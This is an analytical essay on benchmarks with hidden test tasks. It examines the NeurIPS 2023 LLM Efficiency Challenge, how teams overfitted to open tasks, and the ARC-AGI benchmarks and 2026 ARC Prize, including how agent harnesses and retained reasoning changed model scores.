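Each team supplied a Dockerfile, a recipe for rebuilding its software on another machine, but more than half of these files did not work when the organisers ran them. Usually the team had not specified exact versions of the libraries it used, and a later version had broken the software. The organisers repaired what they could. About 10 per cent of submissions ran out of memory while answering questions.

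Sources differ on how many entries advanced from the open stage. Saroufim and colleagues write that the top ten teams in each track advanced to the second round. According to Jindal and colleagues, 30 of 57 submissions in the 4090 track passed a score threshold and were tested on the hidden tasks, and ten teams then advanced to a stage where the organisers repeated their training. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top half of the A100 track, 17 of 33 teams, advanced. The organisers had promised on the contest's website to ask only the top three teams in each track for their training code.

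The two teams' accounts are consistent, and the organisers' figure of ten matches the stage at which they checked the training. The organisers most likely tested about half of the working entries on the hidden tasks, then checked whether the training could be repeated for ten entries in each track.

Rankings changed a great deal between the open and hidden tasks. Birbal came 20th in its track on the open tasks and first on the hidden ones. Across the entries that Saroufim and colleagues compared, the correlation between open and hidden scores was −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). They also report that entries overfitted to the open tasks commonly fell to about chance level on some hidden tasks, and that neither winner had the highest open score.

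### How the teams prepared

To prepare for the hidden tasks, Jindal and colleagues decided to rely as little as possible on HELM's own datasets, and they chose Mistral-7B as their base model so that they could train on more examples within a day. Their winning mixture had about 200,000 examples, half of them from Natural Instructions, the collection of more than 1,600 tasks used in the Tk-Instruct experiments. The other half included 50,000 mathematics problems from MathInstruct, 25,000 questions from Open-Platypus (mostly science and logic) and 15,000 news summaries from CNN/DailyMail, which was one of the open tasks.

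They cut the Natural Instructions tasks to 463 by removing, among others, those in other languages and those on grammar and word meaning, which they thought language models already handled well. They then ran the untuned Mistral-7B on the remaining tasks and took more examples from those where it did badly. They dropped multiple-choice and other exact-answer tasks where it did very badly, because it might not learn them in a day. For tasks with longer written answers, they took 40 per cent of the examples on which the model's answer scored below 0.2 for overlap with the reference, and 10 per cent of the rest. They therefore chose the data mostly by what the base model couldn't yet do across hundreds of tasks, and much less by the six tasks that the organisers had published.

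The winner of the A100 track prepared in nearly the opposite way. Slides from 百分点科技, a Chinese data company known in English as Percent Technology, show a training set built around the published tasks. It sampled five of the six (MMLU, BIG-bench, CNN/DailyMail, TruthfulQA and GSM8K) and added three general instruction collections and one collection of summaries. The team made five versions of the data and noted which scores on the open tasks improved after each. An early version contained competition mathematics problems, like those in the hidden MATH task, but the final version did not.

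Jindal and colleagues understood the rules to ban training on MMLU, so they excluded tasks taken from it. Percent Technology trained on parts of MMLU and won. The Mozilla.ai article says training on HELM data was acceptable because the second stage would use other data.

The team that came second in the A100 track also trained on the open tasks. Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Submission for the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, from Microsoft Research India, describe a harness that sorts each question with a *regular expression*, a pattern that a program looks for in text. The harness decides whether the question calls for factual knowledge or reasoning and sends it to one of several fine-tuned Mistral models. They also altered some of their training questions in the same ways that HELM alters test questions to measure robustness and fairness. (The organisers place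 an entry of this type second in the 4090 track, but the runner-up there used Qwen-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so they may have confused the two.)

Agarwal, Shet and colleagues report in *Learnings from Efficiency Challenge* that the entry scored 90 per cent on TruthfulQA and 100 per cent on BBQ on the leaderboard, compared with 60 and 82 for the untuned Mistral-7B. The entry's MMLU accuracy stayed at 64 per cent. The TruthfulQA and BBQ gains are suspiciously large for a day of training and probably owe a lot to training on the same datasets. The entry still finished second on open and hidden tasks combined. Its router had only two broad categories, so it could send an unfamiliar question to a reasonable one.

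In an earlier experiment, the same team fine-tuned a small Llama model on BBQ alone, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 30 to 46 per cent. A copy trained on TruthfulQA itself scored only 34 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that skills learned on one dataset transfer to another. But both tasks are multiple-choice, so the model may simply have become better at choosing from a list, as in the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

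Park and colleagues, who competed as nextAI, fitted a far larger model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, onto one A100 by storing its weights at low precision. They compared seven versions of their training recipe on samples of 50 questions per task and submitted the one with the best overall win rate. The samples were too small to identify the best version reliably. A score of 90 per cent on 50 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, so if seven equally good versions were each tested on their own 50 questions, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by 11 or 12 points. The seven scores on BBQ ranged from 84 to 96 per cent, which is about that spread.

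nextAI came 7th of 33 in the open stage and 11th of 17 in the hidden one. This looks like a fall from the top quarter to the bottom half, but the 16 weakest teams had gone by then. Among the 17 that remained, nextAI dropped four places, and a team whose hidden rank was purely random would have come 9th on average. Park and colleagues blame some hidden measures that came back as "NULL" (no value) for the low rank. Jindal and colleagues' results have similar blanks for racial stereotyping on SAMSum, for several models including the untuned Mistral-7B, so the missing values may have come from the measure and not from nextAI's model.

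Schuurmans and Ginn, who reached 11th place on the public leaderboard of the 4090 track, had trouble with the bias measures, which are based on how often a model's summaries mention different groups. Training on a dataset meant to reduce bias left their win rate for bias at 0.42. They then raised the *temperature* from 0.3 to 0.7, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. The win rate rose to 0.58 and they gained three places. They thought that choosing unlikely words more often would lead the model to mention under-represented groups more often, and they admit that this was a quick fix. The change left the model's weights exactly as biased as before, so it was clearly tuning to the measure. More random answers could also easily lower scores on a task such as MATH.

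Some teams had trained on hidden tasks without knowing it. In notes on candidate datasets, published under Hugging Face's *Datasets*, one entrant writes that MATH "turned out to be one of the holdout tasks" and that a general instruction dataset in the entry's training mixture contained MATH's training problems. The entrant gives this as one reason for high scores on MATH and GSM8K, and regrets not using two datasets of everyday social and common-sense questions, which might have helped with ETHICS. Schuurmans and Ginn also list MATH among their training data. *NeurIPS 2023*, a collection of another entrant's files published by quyanh, includes several training sets with "samsum" in their names, dated 25 and 26 October 2023, when the contest was closing.

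This was legitimate, because the datasets were public and the organisers had invited teams to use such data. Test answers need not have leaked either, since MATH, for instance, has separate training problems. But for these entries, only the items in a hidden task were new, not the task itself. This weakens the correlation between open and hidden scores, because teams that happened to choose the right dataset gained only on the hidden tasks.

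### Overfitting or different skills

Saroufim and colleagues suggest that the correlations were low either because the entries had overfitted to the open tasks or because the open and hidden tasks required different skills. They add that in both cases the entries had failed to generalise.

There is decent evidence that some teams overfitted to the open tasks. Many trained on those tasks' own datasets and chose between versions of their models by their scores on them, and the organisers saw entries fall to chance level on the hidden tasks. But a base model could be near chance before any tuning. Corr2cause claims and everyday moral questions each have two possible answers, and the untuned Mistral-7B scored 46 per cent on the first and 51 per cent on the second, so an entry built on it could score at chance level even if tuning had not made it worse at either task.

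Neither winner topped the open stage, but this adds little. If open and hidden scores are nearly unrelated, the entry that does best on the hidden tasks will usually rank somewhere in the middle on the open ones, whatever the reason for the weak relation.

The tasks rewarded different strengths. In the final evaluation, the best model overall came first in only one of eight scenarios. The choice of base model also seems to have mattered. The runner-up in the 4090 track beat Birbal on MMLU and GSM8K but scored only 0.03 for overlap with the reference summaries on SAMSum, against 0.13 for Birbal. Agarwal and colleagues had measured its base model, Qwen-14B, at 0.04 on the open summarising task before tuning, compared with 0.10 for Mistral-7B. The runner-up's low score may therefore reflect Qwen's weakness at summarising rather than overfitting by its team.

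The organisers' further claim that under either explanation the entries failed to generalise doesn't follow. A correlation describes the order of the entries and doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped them. If every team had raised its hidden scores by 10 points, the correlation would be the same.

After the contest, Jindal and colleagues tested the untuned Mistral-7B on both sets of tasks, along with Birbal and two other versions they had entered, which were trained on about 400,000 and 700,000 examples. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the five open tasks in the final evaluation and on three of the hidden tasks. It averages the five parts of ETHICS into one score and leaves out SAMSum, which has no accuracy score.

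| Average accuracy (%) | Open tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 52 | 37 |
| 200,000 examples (Birbal) | 55 | 47 |
| 400,000 examples | 54 | 44 |
| 700,000 examples | 53 | 44 |

Birbal scored about 2 points higher than the untuned model on the open tasks and 10 points higher on the hidden ones. Its development gap was therefore smaller than the untuned model's, whereas overfitting would have made it larger. Part of the improvement on MATH, from 2 to 12 per cent, must come from the 50,000 mathematics problems in its training data, and some of the rest may come from learning to answer in the expected form. It did not improve on SAMSum. As the winner, Birbal was also the entry most likely to have benefited from luck on the hidden tasks, but at least one entry clearly did generalise.

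The two larger versions failed to get past the open stage, possibly because of TruthfulQA, where they scored 41 and 46 per cent against 56 for the untuned model. Jindal and colleagues conclude that more training data hurt on open tasks and helped on hidden ones. This is true if we count the measures on which each version came first, because those include robustness, fairness and bias. The smallest version had the best average accuracy on both sets, so by that measure the open stage apparently didn't eliminate a better model.

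The A100 result is harder to explain by overfitting. Percent Technology won even though it trained on most of the open tasks and watched its open scores throughout. Its data may have been varied enough to prevent overfitting, or its rivals may have overfitted just as much. Its MMLU sample also included questions on moral disputes and moral scenarios, which are close in subject to ETHICS and may have helped it there. We can't distinguish between these explanations without the scores of an untuned Qwen-14B on the hidden tasks.

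Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published figures don't show which matters more. The organisers released the submissions, the evaluation code and their additional tasks, so anyone who can get the old software running could test the untuned base models on both sets of tasks.

### How much the correlations can support

The organisers don't say how many entries their correlations cover. They may cover only the finalists, or every entry that faced the hidden tasks. On corr2cause and MATH, which have one measure each, the win rates of the top three in the 4090 track were all eighths, cut to two decimal places (0.25, 0.5, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.87). The organisers therefore apparently compared each finalist with eight others, which would make nine finalists, one fewer than the ten entries that reached the reproduction stage.

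The table gives 95 per cent intervals for both possibilities, using the standard Fisher approximation.

| Track | Correlation | Interval with 10 entries | Interval with all entries in the hidden stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4090 | −0.08 | −0.68 to 0.58 | −0.43 to 0.29 (30 entries) |
| A100 | 0.18 | −0.51 to 0.73 | −0.33 to 0.61 (17 entries) |

With ten entries, the results are compatible with a fairly strong positive relation, no relation, or even a negative one. With the larger numbers of entries, a strong relation in the 4090 track becomes unlikely, but a moderate one in the A100 track remains possible. The intervals also assume well-behaved scores, and a single entry with a software fault, like the one that got nothing right on BIG-bench and GSM8K, can greatly change a correlation among ten entries.

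The selection of entries also lowers the correlations. Only entries that did well on the open tasks went on to the hidden ones, so their open scores were fairly similar, and a narrower range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. If the correlation among all 57 submissions in the 4090 track had been 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, it would have been about 0.33 among the top half and 0.25 among the top ten. Small question samples in the open stage would reduce it further. A correlation near zero among the entries that passed the first stage is therefore weaker evidence against the open tasks than it appears, but it does show that the open scores were of little use for choosing between those entries.

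Saroufim and colleagues also correlated the hidden scores with scores on the full set of tasks, finding 0.85 in the 4090 track, which they described as decent agreement, and 0.2 in the A100 track. But the full set contains the hidden tasks, so this partly compares the hidden scores with themselves. Even if open and hidden scores were unrelated and equally spread out, a full score with the contest's weights of one-third for open tasks and two-thirds for hidden ones would have a correlation of 0.89 with the hidden score.

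By the same reasoning, 0.2 is far too low. With those weights and a correlation of 0.18 between open and hidden scores, a figure of 0.2 would require the hidden scores to vary only about a hundredth as much as the open ones. The organisers retested the finalists on new samples of questions, which would add some noise, but they report that the new scores mostly agreed well with the old. Either they calculated the A100 figure another way, or it's a mistake.

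## The ARC Prize: from similar hidden puzzles to deliberately different ones

In the 2023 contest, some teams trained on hidden tasks by accident, because the organisers had taken those tasks from public datasets. The ARC Prize Foundation writes its own puzzles and keeps some of them secret, which makes such accidents much less likely. In the first two versions of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the hidden puzzles were much like the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, the foundation made the hidden tasks different from the public ones, because it no longer believed that similar tasks tested generalisation.

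Each puzzle in the first two versions has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an invented example, the first grids contain several shapes and the second grids contain only the largest one. The solver has to work out this rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, an average puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

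The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best score had reached 53.5 per cent through *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. The winning score fell to 24 per cent in 2025, when the contest used ARC-AGI-2.

### The public, semi-private and private sets

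| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 800 puzzles (400 for training, 400 for evaluation) | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,120 puzzles (1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation) | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 | 55 |

Descriptions of ARC-AGI-2 give different figures for its hidden puzzles because they include different sets. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, count 240 hidden puzzles, the total for both hidden sets. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a ratio of roughly ten public puzzles to one private puzzle, which is about right if only the 120 fully private puzzles are counted. With all 240 hidden puzzles included, the ratio is less than five to one.

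Most of the 1,000 training puzzles are also older than ARC-AGI-2. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) reports that 767 of them came from ARC-AGI-1. The paper's solver, which searches for short programs, got 304 of the 1,000 right, but the paper cautions that this isn't representative of how it would do on entirely new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A "public score" therefore means little unless we know whether it comes from the training puzzles or the 120 evaluation puzzles.

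The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, each run covers both hidden sets. Teams see their semi-private scores on the leaderboard while the contest is open. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains that the private scores decide the winners.

### Small gaps between similar sets

Systems usually do almost as well on ARC-AGI-2's hidden puzzles as on its public evaluation puzzles. In Johan Land's solver, language models propose answers by reasoning in text, images and code, and a judge model then compares all the reasoning at once. The solver scored 76.1 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private ones. With 120 puzzles in each set, the 95 per cent interval for this 3.2-point gap runs from about −8 to 14 points, so there may be no real gap.

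Scores on one hidden set can also be checked against scores on another. The table compares four teams' interim scores in the 2025 contest with their final ones. NVARC's interim score comes from Nguyen and Trinh, and the other three come from an undated leaderboard for *ARC Prize 2025*. The final scores come from ARC Prize (2025).

| Team | Interim score (%) | Final score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
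| NVARC | 27.64 | 24.03 | −3.6 |
| The ARChitects | 16.94 | 16.53 | −0.4 |
| MindsAI | 15.42 | 12.64 | −2.8 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94 | 6.53 | −5.4 |

All four teams' scores fell, by about 3 points on average, and their order stayed the same. Some teams may have changed their systems between the two scores, but luck alone could account for a drop of this size. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's released model several times with identical configurations, and its semi-private scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, about ten each. With that much variation, the best of ten identical runs would score about 3 points above average on the interim leaderboard but no better than average on the private puzzles.

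These small gaps are good evidence that the teams did not badly overfit to particular puzzles. But, as on Kaggle, a small gap between similar sets doesn't show that a system could solve any other kind of problem.

### Why the organisers stopped trusting similar puzzles

The first two versions guarded against memorisation by using unpublished puzzles, which a system that can only recall solutions can't solve. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models weakened this defence because they can adapt what they learned from enough similar puzzles to hidden ones they haven't seen. A company could generate similar puzzles and train a model on them, and the organisers believe that something like this happened to both early versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Their published evidence, Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code, doesn't show how much familiarity helped.

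The 2026 contest provides better evidence. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. A model this small has presumably learned to do ARC puzzles and hardly anything else, so people can get a respectable score on hidden puzzles just by preparing for that type of puzzle.

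Training on many synthetic puzzles doesn't necessarily help more than training on a few real ones, though. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 different rules and trained NVARC's model on them. Training the model on 1,920 real puzzles instead raised its mean semi-private score from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent, and no version trained on synthetic puzzles had a higher average. The synthetic puzzles may not have been similar enough to the real ones. Their output grids had the same shape as the input in about 10 per cent of pairs, compared with about 70 per cent in the public evaluation set. The base model had also already trained on millions of generated examples, so there may have been little left to gain. The organisers' worry is therefore most convincing for companies that can imitate the real puzzles closely.

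By late 2026, the early versions could barely separate the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with several other models within a few points of it. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 were also a poor guide to scores on ARC-AGI-3 when that version first appeared. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's games, although part of this difference came from the software used to run the games.

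### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

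The 25 public games demonstrate the format. The organisers deliberately made them easier than the 110 hidden games, which use many mechanics that the public games lack and combine mechanics in more complicated ways. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the organisers considered only games that at least two of the ten had completed on first sight. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, to make sure that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

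All the games have the same controls, the same kind of grid, and rules based on the same simple ideas about objects, shapes and movement, even though the organisers call the hidden ones "out-of-distribution". A hidden game is therefore a new task in a known family, but it is further from the published examples than a hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzle is. ARC-AGI-3 itself was more novel when it came out in March 2026, because it introduced a new kind of interaction. The organisers tested four leading models at release, and the best scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. They could run that test only once, because by the summer every laboratory knew what the games were like.

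The hidden games are both harder and different, so a lower score on them is hard to interpret without an untuned baseline. The closest thing to one is GPT-5.6 Sol in the official test software, which scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones. This 5.5-point drop is in the expected direction, but if scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 20 points, its standard error would be nearly 5 points and it could easily be chance.

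### How the games are scored

The score depends on how efficiently the player finishes each level, not only on whether it does. If a typical successful human tester needs $h_l$ actions to finish level *l* and the agent needs $a_l$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. An agent can't score more for a game than the total weight of the levels it finished, however quickly it finished them.

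Suppose an agent finishes the first three levels of a five-level game but takes twice as many actions as people. It scores 0.25 on each of these levels, which together carry 6/15 of the weight, so its score for the game is 10 per cent. If it had been as efficient as people, it would have scored 40 per cent. A model can therefore average 40 per cent across the games without solving 40 per cent of them.

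Squaring the ratio makes improvements look larger. A harness that halves the number of actions can quadruple the score without helping the model finish any more levels. This matters for the comparisons below because some harnesses mainly stop a model from wasting moves.

### Task-specific and domain-specific overfitting

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways to raise a score by preparing for the benchmark. *Task-specific overfitting* means building or training an agent with knowledge of particular public games and testing it on those same games. *Domain-specific overfitting* means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on similar synthetic games or writing strategies for such games into its harness.

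The organisers released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made earlier. It is an extreme case of task-specific overfitting, because it has learned nothing about the games and would be useless on a hidden one. The organisers released it to show why a high score on the public games is not evidence of general ability, and the official leaderboard doesn't report scores on those games.

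Domain-specific overfitting is harder to detect than task-specific overfitting, which hidden games from the same family can expose. For example, a harness might tell the model to press every button once, list what moved, and look for a bar that shrinks with each turn. If this advice worked well on all 110 hidden games, scores on public and hidden games would rise together and there would be no development gap. But the advice would not help with an unrelated task such as reconciling invoices, so only a test from outside the family could expose the overfitting.

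The official leaderboard therefore excludes specially prepared systems that the organisers can identify. Scores with other harnesses go on a separate page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which requires submissions to be general-purpose and reproducible. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the public games. Developers normally report these scores themselves, and the organisers don't usually check them.

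### The harness experiment

To test how far a handmade harness would carry over to other games, the organisers hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The researchers could not yet see the other public games. The organisers then tested the harnesses on the whole public set with the same model.

The effect of using a harness varied greatly between games. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 per cent with or without the harness.

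The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send valid moves, so neither the format nor the interface had held it back on that game. The organisers also concluded that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but their example doesn't really support this, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had seen. The harness carried over almost perfectly to TR87 and not at all to another unfamiliar game.

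Two games are too few to show how often the harness helped. It would be valuable general engineering if it worked on half of all unseen games, but of little general use if it worked only on TR87. BP35 may also have been too hard for Opus 4.6 with any harness. It is fairer to conclude that handmade harnesses carry over unpredictably. That is reason enough not to rely on one when comparing models, but it doesn't justify assuming that every gain from a harness is overfitting.

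### What happened when the models could remember

A few months later, OpenAI found that the official software was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, describes two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move, but the software discarded that reasoning afterwards, so on the next turn the model had its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. When the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part, so the model eventually lost its early moves too.

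They changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other, called *compaction*, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It now solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

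OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own model, and the comparison used only the public games. Some of the rise may also come from the squared scoring rule, under which taking 41 per cent fewer actions on the levels the model already finished would have been enough to produce the same rise. However, the model also solved a new game, so fewer actions on those levels can't account for all of it. For comparison, OpenAI estimates from the organisers' logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

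But neither setting contains information about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Task-specific overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, which we expect to carry over to hidden games.

The organisers then tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With a *provider adapter*, which retains the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, the best score was 99.9 per cent, at a different level of reasoning effort. At the highest effort, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter.

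With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort level. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, and it scored twice as high with reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) as with low effort (17.5 per cent). One possible explanation, which the organisers didn't test, is that a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model that reasons privately loses most of that reasoning.

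Astra was also more efficient than people. With the adapter at the highest effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, but they acknowledge that Astra has passed people on this measure.

### Which harness gains carry over

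Models from other companies show a similar pattern. Faisal reports both standard and adapter scores for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but only the standard score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That model's higher score on ARC Prize's results page presumably comes from an adapter. These scores are in the table with the earlier results.

| Harness | Model | Games | Score without it (%) | Score with it (%) |
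|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded human moves | none | 25 public | – | 100 |
| Duke harness | Opus 4.6 | Variant of TR87 | 0 | 97.1 |
| Duke harness | Opus 4.6 | BP35 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| Provider adapter | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Provider adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3 | 100 |
| Provider adapter | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8 | 97.5 |
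| Provider adapter (presumed) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2 | 97.7 |

The three systems differ in when they acquire knowledge about a game. People put all of the replay program's knowledge into it before the test, so nothing carries over to another game. The provider adapter contains no knowledge of any game. It lets the model keep what it has learned since the game began, which is equally useful in a game that nobody at the company has seen. The Duke harness is in between, because its designers worked from three games and what they learned helped with some others.

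Game-specific code can also be legitimate if the model writes it after encountering the game. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. These programs would fail on other games, just as STeP's hand-written rules would fail on other websites. But Astra wrote its programs in response to the unfamiliar game, while STeP's developers wrote their rules beforehand. PRO-LONG can therefore help on a new game even though the programs from the last one can't. The organisers rightly attribute such results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no computer to program.

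The adapter's gains seem to be real evidence about performance on unseen games. The semi-private games had by then passed through several companies' APIs, so some leakage is possible, but Astra played the same games with both harnesses, so a leak is unlikely to explain the difference in scores. It is less certain whether the gains extend to other domains. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products and reports a similar surprise on another public benchmark, but gives no figures.

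None of this rules out domain-specific overfitting in the models themselves. The leading models' scores rose from under 1 per cent in March to 99.9 per cent in September, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies trained on similar games in between. OpenAI says the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. This is some evidence of wider ability, but it is a single anecdote from the model's maker and doesn't show much about tasks that aren't games.

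The organisers defend the standard harness by arguing that all models should face the same minimal interface and that a truly general system should cope with it. This is reasonable, but the interface isn't neutral, because it lowers some models' scores far more than others'. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness but loses by about 2 points on the higher scores. The adapter score is more useful to someone who wants to know how a product will handle an unfamiliar game, since customers don't use a version that discards its reasoning after every move. The standard score measures the narrower ability to play using only the notes the model writes for itself. The organisers now publish both scores, which seems right.

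*ARC-AGI-3* partly anticipated this, predicting that the best harness ideas would eventually move into the models' own software, as chain-of-thought prompting did. That technique began outside the models, as a way to get them to write out their steps, and companies later built it into their reasoning models.

### The 2026 contest

Unlike the commercial models on the leaderboard, contest entries run offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize removes prize-winning teams that don't publish their solutions. Teams may do domain-specific preparation, and serious teams do a great deal of it. ARC Prize scheduled the submission deadline for 2 November 2026 and the results for 4 December.

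Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Four teams passed the 85 per cent target, which nobody had reached in 2024 or 2025. Tufa Labs came second in the ARC-AGI-2 track and won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, ahead of Fields Model. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

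With 120 private puzzles, Chen's score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so Chen would probably have passed the target on another set of similar puzzles too. A team that only just passed 85 per cent could easily have missed the target on another set, because the standard error at that level is about 3 points.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that one leading entrant scored 87.22 per cent on the puzzles and 75.56 per cent on the games on the interim public leaderboards. The games score is 3 points higher than the score that later won the ARC-AGI-3 track. If the final ranking included that entry, it must have lost at least 3 points on the private games, about the same as the average loss in 2025. Each score is based on at most 55 games, so a difference of this size could be chance, and the entry's high place on the interim leaderboard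 may also have been partly luck.

Frieder's system works much like an agent that writes software. For each puzzle, several agents independently write and test programs that might turn the input grids into the outputs. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. For the games, an agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any reusable scripts. These files remain available when the model's working memory fills up, so they serve a similar purpose to the provider adapters. No weights are trained on the test games, although one selected entry in each track used a model trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

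Like Frieder, Nguyen and Trinh used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a limit of four graphics processors and twelve hours. Their best semi-private score was 56.67 per cent, about 30 points below Frieder's. The difference must therefore come from how the two entrants adapted the model and what they built around it. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result.

Their account also shows how specialised the preparation can be. The model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. To fit the model into the available memory, Nguyen and Trinh removed experts, including some that it used least on ARC training puzzles. Trimming a model this way preserves the abilities it uses for ARC but may remove abilities that other tasks require. With another model, Qwen3.8-27B, they raised the semi-private score from 26.81 to 44.03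 per cent, mostly by changing how the running time was divided. For example, the model attempted every puzzle once at length before retrying any.

They made 189 runs against the semi-private puzzles, enough for that set to serve as development data. They say that private scores were not yet available.

Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 track had less information to work with. Tufa Labs had won a preview contest in 2025 with 12.58 per cent on three private games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. Its entry "The Duck" won the first milestone prize in June 2026. Another prize-winner in that round told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. We would expect this if the organisers succeeded in making the hidden games different, and it left teams with the interim leaderboard as their best source of feedback.

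The winning score of 72.56 per cent therefore measures how well a team can prepare an open model for unseen games when the team already knows the format, the controls and the style of the rules. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

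## How organisers choose, hide and reveal tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation writes its own games and keeps two sets of them hidden. Other organisers have used existing datasets or questions that nobody had written yet, or have hidden models instead of tasks. Entrants can prepare differently for each approach.

### Publishing almost nothing

In the LLM Merging Competition at NeurIPS 2024, teams merged models by combining the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, with little or no further training. Ideally, merging a model tuned for arithmetic with one tuned for chat would produce a model that can do both. The organisers published two datasets, CosmosQA (common-sense questions about short passages) and XSum (one-sentence summaries of news stories), only so that teams could measure their methods' time and memory use. They planned to hide all the tasks used for ranking, with one set for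 the leaderboard and another for the final result.

In the 2023 fine-tuning contest, by contrast, the published tasks counted for a third of the final score. A merging team could also have tuned its model to CosmosQA, but would have gained nothing by it.

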